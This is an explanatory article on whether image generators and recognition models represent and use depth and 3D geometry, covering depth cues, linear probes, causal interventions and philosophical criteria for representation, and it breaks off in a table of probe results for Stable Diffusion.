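# Testing whether image models use internal depth and 3D geometry: probes and interventions

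## Depth in pictures, image models, probes and interventions

Image models are neural networks that generate pictures or take them as input. Many learn only from flat images, without distance measurements, yet researchers can recover a rough map of near and far from the numbers these networks compute internally. Researchers study this mainly with probes, which read a property from a model's internal numbers, and interventions, which change those numbers to see what happens to the output. They don't yet know how much the models use the spatial information that probes find.

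### Depth, normals and layout

Depth is the distance from the camera to the visible surface at each pixel. A depth map is a grid in the shape of the picture, with one such distance per pixel. (The "deep" in "deep network" refers to the number of layers and has nothing to do with it.)

A single photograph does not fix these distances. A toy car at one metre can cover the same pixels as a real car at twenty. Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation*, call the problem "heavily underconstrained", and their depth estimator, MiDaS, does not output metres at all. It outputs relative inverse depth, a number *d* that grows as a surface gets nearer and relates to the true depth *Z* by

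$$d = \frac{a}{Z} + b$$

where the scale *a* and the shift *b* are unknown and can differ from one image to the next. Suppose the output for three surfaces is 5, 3 and 2. Surfaces at 2, 4 and 8 metres would produce that (with *a* = 8 and *b* = 1), but so would surfaces at 2, 3.3 and 5 metres (with *a* = 10 and *b* = 0). The order survives. The distances do not, and neither do their ratios.

Ranftl and colleagues chose this form because their training data had incompatible labels. Depth cameras give depth in metres, reconstructions from many photographs give depth up to an unknown scale, and 3D films give only the sideways offset between the left-eye and right-eye images, up to an unknown scale and shift. Inverse depth works for all three. One way to score a prediction is to fit its scale and shift to the reference map by least squares, then measure the remaining error.

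A generated picture of a hotel room doesn't show a real room, so nobody can measure its depth. Researchers studying image generators instead run a depth estimator such as MiDaS on the finished picture and treat its output, called a pseudo-label, as the correct answer. Any errors the estimator makes carry over into the experiment.

A surface normal is the direction in which the visible surface faces at a given pixel, usually written as an arrow of length one at right angles to the surface. The normals of a floor all point up. Normals follow from how depth changes between neighbouring pixels, but they contain less information than depth. Enlarging a whole scene and moving the camera back in proportion changes every depth but leaves every normal the same. Scene layout is coarser still, and describes where objects and large surfaces such as floors and walls lie in the scene. For example, a bed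 might stand against the back wall with a desk to its left.

### Picture cues

People get some of their sense of distance from having two eyes and a head that moves. A still image offers neither, so people and machines alike have to work from picture cues, features of the flat image that correlate with depth. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, take eight of them from research on human vision:

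- Height in the frame: on level ground, a farther object meets the ground closer to the horizon, so higher up in the picture.
- Apparent size: the same object covers fewer pixels when it is farther off.
- Occlusion: a near object hides part of a far one. This gives an order but no distance.
- Linear perspective: parallel edges, such as rails, run together towards a vanishing point.
- Texture: gravel or brickwork looks finer and denser with distance.
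- Shading and illumination: brightness varies with the angle between surface and light, which mostly reveals changes of depth within one object.
- Focus blur: things in front of or behind the plane of focus lose sharpness.
- Haze: hills some kilometres away look pale and bluish.

Two of these cues come with formulas. If an object has true height *H* and its image is *h* pixels tall, then for a camera of focal length *f* (also in pixels)

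$$Z = \frac{f}{h}H.$$

If instead the object touches flat ground *y* pixels below the horizon, and a level camera sits at height *Y* above that ground, then

$$Z = \frac{f}{y}Y.$$

With a focal length of 700 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall that spans 70 pixels from top to bottom is 15 metres away. A car is also 15 metres away if its wheels meet the road 70 pixels below the horizon in a photograph taken from 1.5 metres above the road. The first calculation requires knowing how big cars are, while the second requires only a flat road and a fixed camera.

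Van Dijk and de Croon tested whether a depth estimator, MonoDepth, relied on an object's size or its height in the frame. They pasted cars into street photographs and varied the size, the height, or both. MonoDepth did well when both changed together. When only the height changed, its distance estimates were still roughly right, though slightly too large and more scattered. When only the size changed, its estimates stayed the same. They also cropped the photographs higher or lower, as if the camera had tilted, and the estimated distances to obstacles shifted.

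That result comes from one older network, trained on footage from a car-mounted camera. A newer estimator, Depth Anything V2, does better on size but still handles some cues much better than others. In *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026) rendered scenes with five similar objects, one of them larger or smaller than the rest and at a different distance. They placed the camera so that the odd object looked level with the others, then added cues back one at a time. The model put the odd object on the correct side 99% of the time when the cue was height in the frame and 91% when it was relative size, but only 47% with occlusion alone and 51% with light and shadow alone, where chance is 50%. On real photographs with several cues combined, it reached 94%. So a network can produce very good depth maps of ordinary photographs while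 relying on a few cues, and testing it on such photographs will rarely reveal this.

### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

Unlike MonoDepth and Depth Anything V2, the models discussed from here on were not built to estimate depth. The first kind is image generators. The best-studied example is Stable Diffusion, which follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

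The design has two parts. The first is an autoencoder, which is trained first and compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. It can then expand the latent back into a picture with little visible loss. In Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each, which is 48 times fewer numbers. The second part is the diffusion model itself, which works only on latents.

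During training, the software adds random noise to the latent of a real picture, a little or a lot depending on a randomly chosen step *t*, and the network has to predict the noise. Its training objective is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

where ε is the noise actually added, *z<sub>t</sub>* the noisy latent, τ(*y*) the encoded caption, and ε<sub>θ</sub> the network's prediction. Nothing in this expression refers to distance. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise in it, removes part of that, and repeats. After the last step the autoencoder's decoder turns the clean latent into pixels.

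The network itself is a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the grid in stages, from 64 by 64 positions down to 8 by 8, and its second half enlarges it again. At every stage each position has an activation, a vector of several hundred to over a thousand numbers. Two sorts of layer matter for questions about space. A convolutional layer updates each position from its immediate neighbours. A self-attention layer updates it from the whole grid: the layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position, compares each query with all the keys, and replaces the activation with an average of the values weighted by how well they match,

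$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where *d* here is the length of the query and key vectors. Judging near and far often means comparing distant parts of a picture, which is one reason researchers look for depth in these layers.

The text prompt comes in through cross-attention. This is the same calculation, except that the keys and values come from the words of the prompt, which a separate text encoder has turned into vectors. Many later generators use a transformer (a network built mainly from attention layers) in place of the U-Net, but they add and remove noise in much the same way. The version of Stable Diffusion also matters because version 1 was trained without depth information, while version 2.0 introduced a variant that takes a depth map as an extra input, so a depth signal inside that variant would be unsurprising.

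### How recognition models take a picture in

A recognition model runs the other way, from image to features or labels. Most current ones are vision transformers. The model cuts the picture into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image gives 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, 768 numbers long in the common "Base" size, and the model adds a code for the patch's position. That code alone gives the model one picture cue, height in the frame. A stack of layers, twelve in the Base size, then updates the vectors. Each layer mixes information between patches by self-attention, processes each patch separately with a small network, and adds the result to the existing vectors. The final vectors are the model's features.

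What these features contain depends on the training goal. Classification models are trained to label the main object in each picture from a fixed list. Self-supervised models are trained without labels, often by matching features for two different crops of the same photograph or by filling in hidden patches. DINOv2 is the best-known model of this family. CLIP and SigLIP are trained to match images with text, so that a picture's features lie close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions.

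None of the three training goals rewards getting distances right, and a model's goal does not predict how much it learns about depth. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) tested how well small predictors could use the features of 20 pre-trained models to solve six tasks based on picture cues, such as finding the horizon or matching shadows to objects. CLIP came last. SigLIP, which has a similar goal but was trained on about nine times as much data, did far better. DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion both finished in the top five, and several models with no depth training beat MiDaS, which was trained extensively on depth. A model's rank on the cue tasks correlated with its rank at estimating depth but had little to do with how well it classified objects.

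### Two explanations for one room

When an image model is prompted for a hotel room, the floorboards in the picture usually converge, the far chair is smaller than the near one, and the bed hides part of the wall. The model could produce such a picture by representing the room's geometry, with surfaces at distances from a viewpoint. It could also do so by learning only regularities of flat images, such as that chairs higher in the frame are smaller and stripes on a floor narrow towards the top. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) ask which of these explanations is true of Stable Diffusion, adapting the question from an earlier debate over whether language models learn anything beyond surface correlations between words.

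Mistakes in the pictures look like evidence for the second explanation. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) collected real photographs and images generated from the same captions. They trained a classifier on pixels to tell the two apart and kept the images on which it was unsure or wrong. They then ran three classifiers on these hard cases without giving them access to the pixels. One received only the line segments in the image, one an estimate of how each pixel is oriented towards the horizon and vanishing points, and one the outlines of objects and their shadows. The classifiers achieved an area under the ROC curve between 0.72 and 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the generators of the day could not reliably reproduce the geometry of real images.

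That is good evidence about the pictures but weaker evidence about the models. A classifier can separate two sets of images by their lines because one set breaks the rules of perspective, or only because the sets differ in composition. A network could also have a decent internal estimate of depth and still render it badly, as Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge. Testing whether a model represents geometry therefore requires looking inside it, whether its pictures are coherent or flawed.

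### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small predictor, usually linear, that researchers train to read some property from the activations of a model whose weights are frozen. The predictor has to be simple, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out, because otherwise the result is trivial. A large enough network could work out depth from the raw pixels, so its success would reveal nothing about the model under study. Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on Stable Diffusion's self-attention layers to predict the MiDaS depth map of the finished picture. For one hotel room, the probe's output already had the layout of the room at step 5 of 15, when the decoded image was still mostly noise. MiDaS itself, run on the half-finished images, failed until step 11, though the comparison somewhat favors the probe because MiDaS wasn't built for noisy images. *Probing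 Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) notes that linear probes measure what a readout can decode, "not what a model uses or contains". A probe therefore cannot show that the later steps depend on the signal it found.

An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activations while it runs. Everything else is held fixed, so any difference in the output must come from the change. Researchers may push a signal in some direction, erase it, or replace it with the matching signal from another image. For example, Chen and colleagues used a probe to predict the outline of a motorbike from a model's activations. They then altered those activations so that the predicted outline moved, and let the generation continue with the same prompt and starting noise. The motorbike moved in the finished picture, and by repeating this they made a short sequence of it travelling.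 The signal therefore controls where the motorbike appears in the frame. This does not show that the model represents depth, because a model could move an object across the picture without representing how far away it is.

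## What it means for a model to use depth

"Using depth" can mean several things, and an experiment can support one of them without supporting the others. For example, the depth probe and the motorbike experiment on Stable Diffusion support different claims, and neither shows that the model uses depth. Claims about a depth signal fall into four levels of strength.

### Four claims

| Claim | What it says | What supports it | What counts against it |
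|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | A probe can read depth from the activations at a layer. | The probe predicts depth well on new pictures. | Probes do no better than guessing. |
| Passed on | What later layers carry about depth depends on the signal at this layer. | Changing the signal changes the depth that probes read from later layers. | The later readings stay the same. |
| Controls the output | Changing the signal changes the model's own output in the corresponding way. | Pushing the signal towards "far" makes the model draw the object farther away. | The output stays the same, or changes in ways unrelated to depth. |
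| Used as depth | The signal controls the output because it stands for distance, not because it stands for a correlated picture cue. | When a cue and the distance disagree, the signal and the output follow the distance. | They follow the cue. |

Whether a model counts as encoding depth depends partly on the probe. A more flexible probe might succeed where a linear one fails, so a failure doesn't rule out that the model encodes depth. A success can also mislead, because the probe may have picked up a cue such as height in the frame instead of depth. Researchers add control tasks and baselines to check for this.

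A depth signal can persist through a model's layers without affecting its output. In a vision transformer, each layer adds to the existing vectors, so a depth signal from layer 3 may survive to layer 12 simply because no layer erased it. If the final step doesn't use the signal at layer 12, changing it there won't change the output.

To show that a depth representation controls the output, an intervention must also change the output in the way a change in depth would, since enough damage to any activation will spoil a picture. In a generator, the object should look nearer or farther. A classifier outputs a label such as "dog", which has no depth, so researchers have to say in advance which mistakes a loss of depth should cause. These might include confusing toy cars with real ones.

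### A hidden state with two numbers

Imagine a tiny network that receives photographs of a crate on level ground and outputs how tall, in pixels, to draw a person standing beside it. With a focal length of 500 pixels and a person 1.6 metres tall, the right answer for a crate at *Z* metres is 500 × 1.6 / *Z*, or 800/*Z*. The hidden state has two numbers, *u* and *v*, and both equal *Z*. The output reads only the first:

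$$\text{height} = \frac{800}{u}$$

For three photographs, with an average distance of 5 metres, the network behaves as follows.

| | Crate at 2 m | Crate at 5 m | Crate at 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state (*u*, *v*) | (2, 2) | (5, 5) | (8, 8) |
| Output | 400 px | 160 px | 100 px |
| Output with *v* set to its mean, 5 | 400 px | 160 px | 100 px |
| Output with *u* set to its mean, 5 | 160 px | 160 px | 160 px |

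Both *u* and *v* encode depth, but only *u* controls the output. A probe can recover distance perfectly from *u*, from *v*, or from any weighted sum of the two whose weights add up to one, so the probe's weights don't show which number the network uses. Setting *v* to its mean doesn't change the output, while setting *u* to its mean makes every person the same height. Setting *u* to 8 when the crate is at 2 metres produces a person 100 pixels tall, which is the correct height for a crate at 8 metres. Fixing *u* at 5 stops the network from scaling people with distance, but a probe on *v* still recovers every distance perfectly.

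If we add a second layer that copies both numbers, and the output depends only on the copy of *u*, then changing *v* still changes its copy. A probe on the second layer would detect that change, even though the network passes *v* on without using it to compute the output.

One could also build a twin network whose output reads *v* instead of *u*. On every photograph, the twin would have the same hidden state and output as the original. No probe could therefore tell the two apart, but setting *v* to 5 would distinguish them.

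### Why networks carry signals they do not need

Training can leave a network with information that does nothing, like the idle number. The classic evidence comes from language. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help to tell the answers apart. They then froze the networks and trained probes to tell past from present in sentences of both kinds. For one recurrent network, the probe scored 82.8%, against 82.9% for the same design trained on equally many sentences of mixed tense. Guessing would score 50%. Results were similar for probes of whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

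Much of the tense information came from the word vectors, which the researchers had taken from an earlier model. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%. That was still above chance, and accuracy was still almost the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task to make clear what information the network needed. The network compared two strings made of the letters *a* and *b*, and the right answer depended only on whether both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* into a random half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could tell whether a string contained one considerably more often than chance. When the hidden state was smaller, the *c* was harder to recover but task accuracy held steady, which suggests that networks carry useless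 information partly because they have room for it.

These were small text networks, not transformers, so the percentages don't transfer to image models. The networks could also have used tense without needing it, because a network can learn to react to a signal that never helps it. The probing experiments did not test for this by changing the tense signal and checking whether the networks' answers changed. But a probe scored about as well where training gave no reason to track tense as where it might have, so the score alone is no evidence that a network uses tense.

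With pictures, some encoding of depth is close to inevitable. Write *x* for the picture, *h* for the activations a layer computes from it, and *I* for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

$$I(Z; h) \le I(Z; x)$$

because a layer can't add information about the scene that the picture lacks. If one could reconstruct the picture from the activations, the two sides are equal. Any layer that preserves most of the picture therefore preserves most of what the picture reveals about depth, whatever the model does with it. What a probe can add is a measure of how easily the depth comes out.

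Restricting probes to linear ones may not solve this problem. Neuroscientists have relied on a similar argument for linear classifiers, which they train on brain scans to tell which of several things a person was looking at. They reason that the brain can extract whatever a linear classifier can, because a neuron further along also adds up weighted inputs. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the resulting inference "the decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. A linear classifier will use any weighted sum that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain computes that sum.

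Their best example is motion. Most cells in the brain area MT respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, are sensitive to motion. Yet when Seymour and colleagues decoded scans of the two areas, a classifier reached 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in MT. Ranking the areas by decoding accuracy would have wrongly picked V1 as the one more specialized for motion. A failure to decode can also mislead. Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of a face from scans of certain patches of the macaque brain, even though recordings from single neurons showed that those patches represent it strongly.

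Ritchie and colleagues also don't think a decoded signal that predicts behaviour is enough to show that the brain uses it, since a brain area may carry information that only correlates with what the brain does use. They are more hopeful about tests in which the arrangement of activity patterns predicts behaviour in detail. In one such test, people took longer to categorise an object the closer its activity pattern was to the classifier's boundary.

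Part of this problem comes from scanners, whose resolution is too coarse to pick out the small columns of cells that respond alike. Researchers studying an artificial network can record every activation exactly. But a linear classifier trained on those activations will still use any information that helps it predict, whether or not the network uses that information. In the toy network, a linear probe on *v* has no error.

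Some philosophers would still say that *v* represents depth. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an informational view, on which representing something means carrying information about it, so probes give direct evidence of what a network represents. In *What are representations for?*, Cao (2022) distinguishes this sense, activity that varies with something of interest, from one in which a representation plays a functional role, such as carrying information for a user. Both numbers in the toy network represent depth in the first sense, but only *u* does in the second, because nothing reads *v*. Much of the disagreement about whether image models "represent" depth arises because people use the word in different senses.

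### What an intervention has to hold fixed

The idle number *v* behaves like a barometer. A barometer's reading correlates with storms because air pressure affects both, but nobody can start a storm by moving the needle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this case to explain a view of causation developed by Judea Pearl and James Woodward, among others, on which causes are things one could change in order to change their effects. With *X* for the reading and *Y* for the storm,

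$$P(Y \mid X = x) \ne P(Y) \quad\text{but}\quad P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = P(Y)$$

where *do* means that somebody sets the reading to *x* instead of finding it there. A probe measures a correlation between activations and depth. Whether a signal is passed on or controls the output depends on what happens under *do*.

Woodward's version sets four conditions on a proper intervention. The intervention must be the only thing that determines the signal's value. It must not affect the output by a route that bypasses the signal, and it must not depend on anything else that affects the output by such a route. It must also leave the output's other causes unchanged. A drug trial can violate the second condition when patients recover because of a placebo effect. Taking the drug is then correlated with recovery, even though the drug itself is useless and the experimenter decided who took it.

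The first condition is easy to meet in a neural network because researchers can overwrite its activations directly. The other routes are harder to rule out, because one activation vector encodes texture, brightness and object identity along with depth. An edit meant to change depth may also scramble the texture information, and if a classifier then fails, that may be the cause.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for testing whether a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

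A successful probe is enough for the information criterion. For use, Harding asks what happens to the output when an intervention removes information about the property and leaves everything else alone. Since nobody knows how the later layers decode the property, probes have to stand in for them. Let *h* be the activation vector, *T* the intervention, *g* any successful probe for the property that could plausibly resemble what the later layers do, and *g′* any such probe for a different property. The intervention has to satisfy

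$$H\big(g(T(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g'(h)\,\|\,g'(T(h))\big) \approx 0$$

for all of them. Here *H* is entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far one prediction has moved from another. In words, every probe for depth should become less certain, while probes for texture, brightness and so on should give nearly the same answers as before. (Harding works with properties that come as a short list of labels, such as singular and plural, so to apply the test to depth one would first sort distances into bands.)

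If removing information makes a system's output worse "in an expected way", the system was using that information. The errors must be the kind that losing the information would cause. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children", and an intervention removes the information that the subject is singular. The model should now split its predictions between "is" and "are". If it confidently predicts "was" instead, its performance has changed, but the change isn't evidence that it was using the distinction between singular and plural. Similarly, an image generator that has lost depth should get relative sizes or overlaps wrong. If the hotel rooms it generates turn green instead, the edit has probably affected something other than depth.

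Whether the toy network uses depth depends on which part one tests. Changing *v* alone never affects the output, so the network does not use *v*. An intervention on the pair counts as removing depth only if it reduces the information in both numbers, and when it does, the network draws the heights wrong. So "the layer uses depth" can be true even when the network does not use most of the depth signal in that layer.

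Harding also considers interventions in early layers, where much processing remains between the edit and the output. A back-up mechanism may cancel the effect, or the edit may push the activations to values that never normally occur. She suggests treating the next layer as the reader and checking how the edit changes that layer's predictions. For depth, a positive result would support the claim that the signal is passed on, but the signal could still have no effect on the output.

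Harding wants the misrepresentation criterion because representations should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Her test is to correct the signal and see whether the output improves. But *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a list of criteria can omit misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the criterion redundant for its own purposes. The possibility of error still matters for depth, because a signal can be wrong about distance only if it represents distance.

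### Distance or height in the frame

Suppose an intervention on the toy network passes every check, and *u* clearly controls how tall the person is. *u* could still be a signal for the crate's height in the frame. All the training photographs show crates on level ground, taken by a level camera 1.5 metres up, so a crate at *Z* metres meets the ground *y* = 500 × 1.5 / *Z* pixels below the horizon. One network might work out *Z* by weighing several cues, while another might just compute 750/*y*. On every training photograph, *u* has the same value in both, and setting it to 8 has the same effect, so neither a probe nor an intervention on *u* can distinguish the two networks.

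If two descriptions of a signal, such as "distance" and "height in the frame", fit the model's behaviour equally well in every case, the choice between them may be only a choice of words. Harding accepts a version of this view, holding that it may be indeterminate which of two properties the activations represent when the two correlate in the training data and no intervention can change one without the other.

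In his account of representation, Nicholas Shea looks for internal states that have exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and that are used in internal processing to carry out some task. In the training photographs, both the distance and the height correlate with *u*, and either would explain the network's success at its task, so Shea's account doesn't by itself settle whether *u* represents the distance or the height.

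The philosopher Frances Egan holds that the content of a representation explains nothing. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, presents her argument as setting two requirements for content to be explanatory: it must be essential to the explanation, and it must be naturalistic (roughly, specifiable without relying on anyone's interpretation). He replies with a case from neuroscience that he thinks meets both. Egan does want to be a realist about the causal structures that carry the content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, suspect that this middle position is unstable and that one natural end point is pragmatism about both the structures and the content, a view they associate with Cao. A pragmatist about depth would be satisfied with a signal that researchers can find again and manipulate to get the results they want.

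The two descriptions fit the training photographs equally well, but they don't make the same predictions "in every case", as the "only words" view requires. If the crate is on a platform 0.75 metres high, still 5 metres from the camera, its lower edge is 500 × 0.75 / 5 = 75 pixels below the horizon. A network that computes 750/*y* then sets *u* to 10 and draws a person 80 pixels tall, while one that tracks distance sets *u* to 5 and draws the person at the correct height of 160 pixels. Harding also suggests running the intervention on inputs where the usual correlation between the properties doesn't hold. Researchers have begun to build such inputs, called cue conflicts, for models that answer questions about pictures.

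The platform picture alone doesn't prove that *u* represents distance. If the crates in the photographs are all the same size, *u* could be tracking how many pixels the crate covers, which would still give 5 metres on the platform. Ruling that out requires another picture with a larger or smaller crate, and each further cue needs its own picture.

A still picture gives no access to distance except through cues, so a signal that stands for distance has to combine them and stay roughly right when any one of them is misleading. This makes intermediate results hard to score. If *u* comes out at 7 for the crate on the platform, the network may well be averaging a cue that points to 5 with one that points to 10, as a reasonable estimate of distance might. Whether a model uses a signal as depth is therefore partly a matter of degree, and the strength of the claim that it does depends on the range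 of cue conflicts over which the claim has held up.

Even a clear failure, with *u* at 10, could mean that *u* is a correct signal for height in the frame or a mistaken signal for distance. Harding allows that a representation can be wrong because the inputs have become unusual, even if nothing inside the system has malfunctioned, and platforms are unusual for this network. If *u* also responds to overlap and haze when height gives no information, it is reasonable to call it an estimate of distance that relies too heavily on height, but if only height ever changes it, there is no need to describe it in terms of distance.

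This is harder with generators, because a generated room has no true distances to check a signal against. But researchers can still change the signal and see how objects move in the picture. As objects recede, those below eye level appear higher in the frame and those above eye level appear lower. If the signal stands for distance, pushing it towards "far" should make a chair on the floor rise in the frame, a ceiling lamp sink, and both shrink. If it stands for height in the frame, both should rise. A signal for closeness to the horizon would also pass this test, and ruling that out requires the crate on the platform again.

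## Training a depth probe, and what probes have decoded

To train a depth probe, researchers must choose how to express depth as a number, where to get the correct answers, which activations to give the probe, and how flexible to make it. These choices can affect the score as much as the model does. CLIP, for example, scores 99 out of 100 on one published depth test and comes last on another. The steps are easiest to follow in Chen and colleagues' study of Stable Diffusion v1, which used about the simplest probe possible.

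### Choosing the property and the labels

Distance in metres is the hardest target to predict, because a single photograph doesn't fix the scale. Probes can predict it when the pictures show similar scenes taken with similar cameras. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict metres for photographs of rooms. With photographs of single objects, probes trained on metres learned each object's average distance but none of its shape, so the researchers rescaled every object's depth from 0 at its nearest point to 1 at its farthest. A probe for relative inverse depth, the quantity MiDaS outputs, doesn't need to recover the scale for any kind of picture. Predicting only which of two regions is farther away is easier still.

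For real photographs, the labels can come from a depth camera. NYUv2, a widely used dataset of indoor scenes, was filmed with a Microsoft Kinect, which records distances along with colours, so its labels don't contain another network's errors. To get an image generator's activations for a photograph, researchers compress the photograph into a latent, add noise and run the network once. These activations show how the generator processes an existing picture, which may differ from how it creates a new one. Pseudo-labels let researchers study the generator's own pictures, but they include the depth estimator's errors.

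Chen and colleagues chose pseudo-labels. They generated 1,000 pictures from 1,000 different prompts, using 15 denoising steps for each, and ran MiDaS on them. They also ran TRACER, a network that outlines the most eye-catching object in a picture, to get a cruder label with two values, object and background. They removed violent and sexual images, pictures with visibly corrupted objects (about 10%), pictures without depth, such as black-and-white comic art, and pictures in which TRACER found no object. That left 617 pictures, which they split into 246 for training and 371 for testing.

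The filtering makes the labels more reliable, because MiDaS was trained on natural images and may misestimate the depth of a distorted chair. It also removes the images in which the model's internal depth was most likely to differ from the visible scene, so the scores apply to successful generations.

### Choosing the layer and the denoising step

Stable Diffusion's U-Net has 16 self-attention layers. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer at each of the 15 steps, or 240 probes for each kind of label. They focused on self-attention because convolutional layers had done worse in a preliminary comparison. The convolutional scores started to improve only where the grid had shrunk to 8 by 8 positions. At that size, a 3-by-3 filter covers a large part of the picture, which fits the idea that judging depth requires comparing distant parts of a scene.

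Researchers can also search for the best layer. In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues compared eight stages of the U-Net at about 50 noise levels. They chose the best combination on one set of images and measured it on another. A score from the first set would be too high, since a few of the roughly 400 combinations will do well on those images by luck. The same stage was best for all seven properties they tested, and it lies in the middle of the half of the U-Net that enlarges the grid.

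El Banani and colleagues avoided the choice by giving their probe activations from several layers at once, reasoning that a model may spread depth information across them. Such a probe is less likely to miss a signal, but it doesn't show where the signal is.

In *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion transformers and tested each layer on a task other than depth, matching the same part of two different objects, such as the ears of two dogs. Scores rose through the layers and then fell. Meng and colleagues argue that the signal needed for matching remains, but the network adds another on top of it, encoding the noise or whatever else the network has to predict. The usual explanation is that the signal becomes too fine-grained for the task. If Meng and colleagues' account also holds for depth, a drop in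 a depth probe's score after the middle layers doesn't mean that the model has discarded depth.

Meng and colleagues also switched off the small per-position networks in the early layers of one of their models. The matching score rose, but so did the model's prediction error, from 0.385 to 0.418. Damaging a network can therefore make a property easier to read out while making the network's predictions worse, which is a good reason not to treat a probe score as a measure of how much the network uses that property.

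The denoising step causes confusion because "early" has two opposite meanings. A noisy latent is a mixture,

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where *z*<sub>0</sub> is the clean latent, ε is noise, and α<sub>t</sub> falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* grows. Generation runs backwards, from large *t* to small. When Chen and colleagues write about early steps, they mean the start of generation, when the latent is mostly noise. Researchers who feed in real photographs often mean small *t*, when there is hardly any. Once one allows for this, the findings agree fairly well. Chen and colleagues got their best scores at the end of generation, and Zhan and colleagues found depth easiest to read at *t* = 60 on a scale that runs to 1,000. El Banani and colleagues also found that low noise worked best, and used *t* = 1.

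### Choosing the probe, the loss and the score

Chen and colleagues' depth probe is a single list of weights, one for each number in the activation vector. In the layers with a 16 by 16 grid, that is 1,280 weights. At each position the probe multiplies every number by its weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{d} = \mathrm{Interp}(W a)$$

*a* is the grid of activations, *W* is the weights, and Interp enlarges the small depth map to 512 by 512 pixels, so each predicted value covers a 32-by-32-pixel square. The probe uses the same weights at every position and predicts each value from the activations at that position alone. If depth requires comparing the near and far ends of a table, that comparison must have happened inside Stable Diffusion.

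El Banani and colleagues object to linear probes for depth because nobody has given a reason why a network should store depth in a linear form. A classifier has to make its categories linearly separable at its last layer, but depth is not a category. Suppose a layer in the crate network from earlier stores the distance *Z* exactly, and a researcher trains a linear probe on it with MiDaS-style labels, which follow 1/*Z*. For crates at 2, 5 and 8 metres, the correct answers are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.125, but the best straight line gives 0.46, 0.28 and 0.09. The probe makes these errors even though the layer stores the exact distance, because a linear probe can't turn a distance into its inverse.

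El Banani and colleagues therefore used a small convolutional network, modelled on the output stage of a depth estimator. It divides the range from 0 to 10 metres into 256 bins, each about 4 centimetres wide, estimates the probability of each bin for every pixel, and averages the bin centres, weighted by those probabilities. Such a probe can recover depth from a curved encoding, but it can also compare neighbouring positions, so it may do some of the depth estimation itself.

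The loss determines which errors the probe tries hardest to avoid. Chen and colleagues used the Huber loss, which for an error *e* and a threshold δ is

$$L(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le \delta \\ \delta\left(|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Large errors count in proportion to their size, not its square, so a few badly wrong pixels don't dominate the training, such as those where MiDaS has misplaced the edge of an object. Chen and colleagues also tried penalizing abrupt changes in depth, a penalty many depth estimators use. It made the probes worse (in one layer the error rose from 0.474 to 0.501) because neighbouring values in such a coarse map represent large squares of the picture, which often differ in depth.

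For scoring depth they used the root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better. MiDaS output has no unit, so the figure means little until one compares it with the same probe on other activations. For the object mask they used the Dice coefficient,

$$D = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where *A* is the set of pixels the probe marks as object and *B* the set in TRACER's mask. If both contain 100 pixels and share 85 of them, the score is 0.85.

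### What the linear probes found in Stable Diffusion

For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of Stable Diffusion's U-Net with random weights. They also trained them on a self-attention layer in the autoencoder, to see whether the probes could already decode depth from the compressed image before the diffusion model processes it.

| Source of activations | Dice, step 5 | Dice, step 15 | RMSE, step 5 | RMSE, step 15 |
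|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (average of decoder layers) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
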